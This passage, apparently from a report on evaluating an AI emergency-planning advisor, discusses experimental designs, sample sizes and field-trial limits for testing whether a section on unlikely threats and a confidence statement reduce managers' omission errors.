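With 76 people in the control group, the study could detect a difference of about 18 points between having no advisor and having an advisor without the section. It was too small to show reliably whether the confidence statement makes the section more or less effective. Detecting a 15-point difference between the section's effect with and without the statement would take about four times as many people, or roughly 1,200 across the four versions.

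### Finding enough professionals

Few researchers can recruit hundreds of emergency managers, many of whom run an office alone. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or online crowd workers. Even the West Point researchers, who could invite a whole course and offer bonus marks, got responses from only 236 of 529 cadets. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used 150 members of the Spanish public to test judgements about defendants' guilt, although it acknowledges that prison and court officials would have been the appropriate sample.

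Tests with members of the public can show whether people notice the section on low-ranked threats, understand "about 1%" and find the river records within two minutes. They can also identify bad wordings cheaply. They can't show how often a working manager would miss the flood, because a manager, unlike these participants, knows what past floods looked like and may have to answer for the decision.

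An experiment with mammograms suggests that the direction of an effect may carry over between levels of expertise better than its size. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw ten correct AI suggestions, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, a drop about two-fifths smaller.

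A smaller study could give each manager two critical trials, one with the section and one without, in random order and with different dangers. Suppose 15% miss the danger in both trials, 25% miss it only when the section is absent, and 10% miss it only when the section is present. The overall miss rates would again be 40% without the section and 25% with it, and the study would need about 120 managers. However, a manager who notices the first danger may search harder for the second, so the researchers should also analyse the first critical trial separately.

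### Repeated use, exercises and field trials

A one-hour laboratory session can't show how managers will behave after reading 50 reports. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes over time. Karraz and Shahin predict that people will trust an AI system's silence more as its good record grows. To test this, managers could work through one planning case a week for eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, would get the critical trial in the first week and the rest in the eighth. If the later group misses the flood more often, familiarity has made the problem worse. The same comparison would show whether people stop reading the section once they have seen it several times.

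Tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency together, are closer to real work because colleagues can question the advice. They can't replace the experiment, because each table of five people makes only one joint decision, so the main comparison would take 304 tables and 1,520 officials. But researchers can listen to the discussion and learn why a team dismissed the flood line, which they couldn't learn from a record of clicks.

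A field trial could randomly assign different versions of the advisor to real events. It should never include planted omissions or deliberately wrong advice, since people could die. Disasters are also too rare to measure the advisor's effect reliably. If each festival has a 1% risk of flooding, about ten in 1,000 will flood. Cutting omission errors from 40% to 25% would then mean two or three floods hit unprotected campsites instead of four, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Researchers should instead ask independent experts to judge whether each county's plan dealt with every serious threat in the files, without telling them which version its manager used.

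### Results that would count against the behaviour

The section would fail most clearly if managers ignored it. If 40% of people missed the flood both with and without the section, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from an 11-point fall to an 11-point rise. That would rule out the hoped-for 15-point fall, but not a smaller benefit. By the earlier estimates, moving the tents saves $350,000 and an extra line costs $7,500 in lost attention, so a fall of just over two points would cover the cost of the line. Detecting a fall that small would take about 8,000 people per group. If the test detects no effect, developers should therefore try rewriting or moving the section before they abandon it.

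A rise in total decision loss would be more serious, even if omission errors fell. This could happen if participants protected the campsite but neglected the crowd crush, or spent heavily on remote threats at the other events. The $7,500 figure was a guess, and this study would start to replace it with evidence by measuring how many people still act on the main warnings when the section is present.

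The section on unlikely threats could also make the report look complete, so that a manager who reads it after the main list may conclude that nothing else can go wrong. A second experiment should test this by leaving the flood out of both the main list and the section. If people who see the section miss the flood more often than those who don't, developers would have to weigh that harm against the benefit of alerting people to the threats the section does include.

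The confidence statement would fail if it made people reject right advice as readily as wrong advice. Participants might rate such an advisor as more honest in questionnaires, and even say they trust it more, while making worse decisions. In that case the developers should change or remove the statement.
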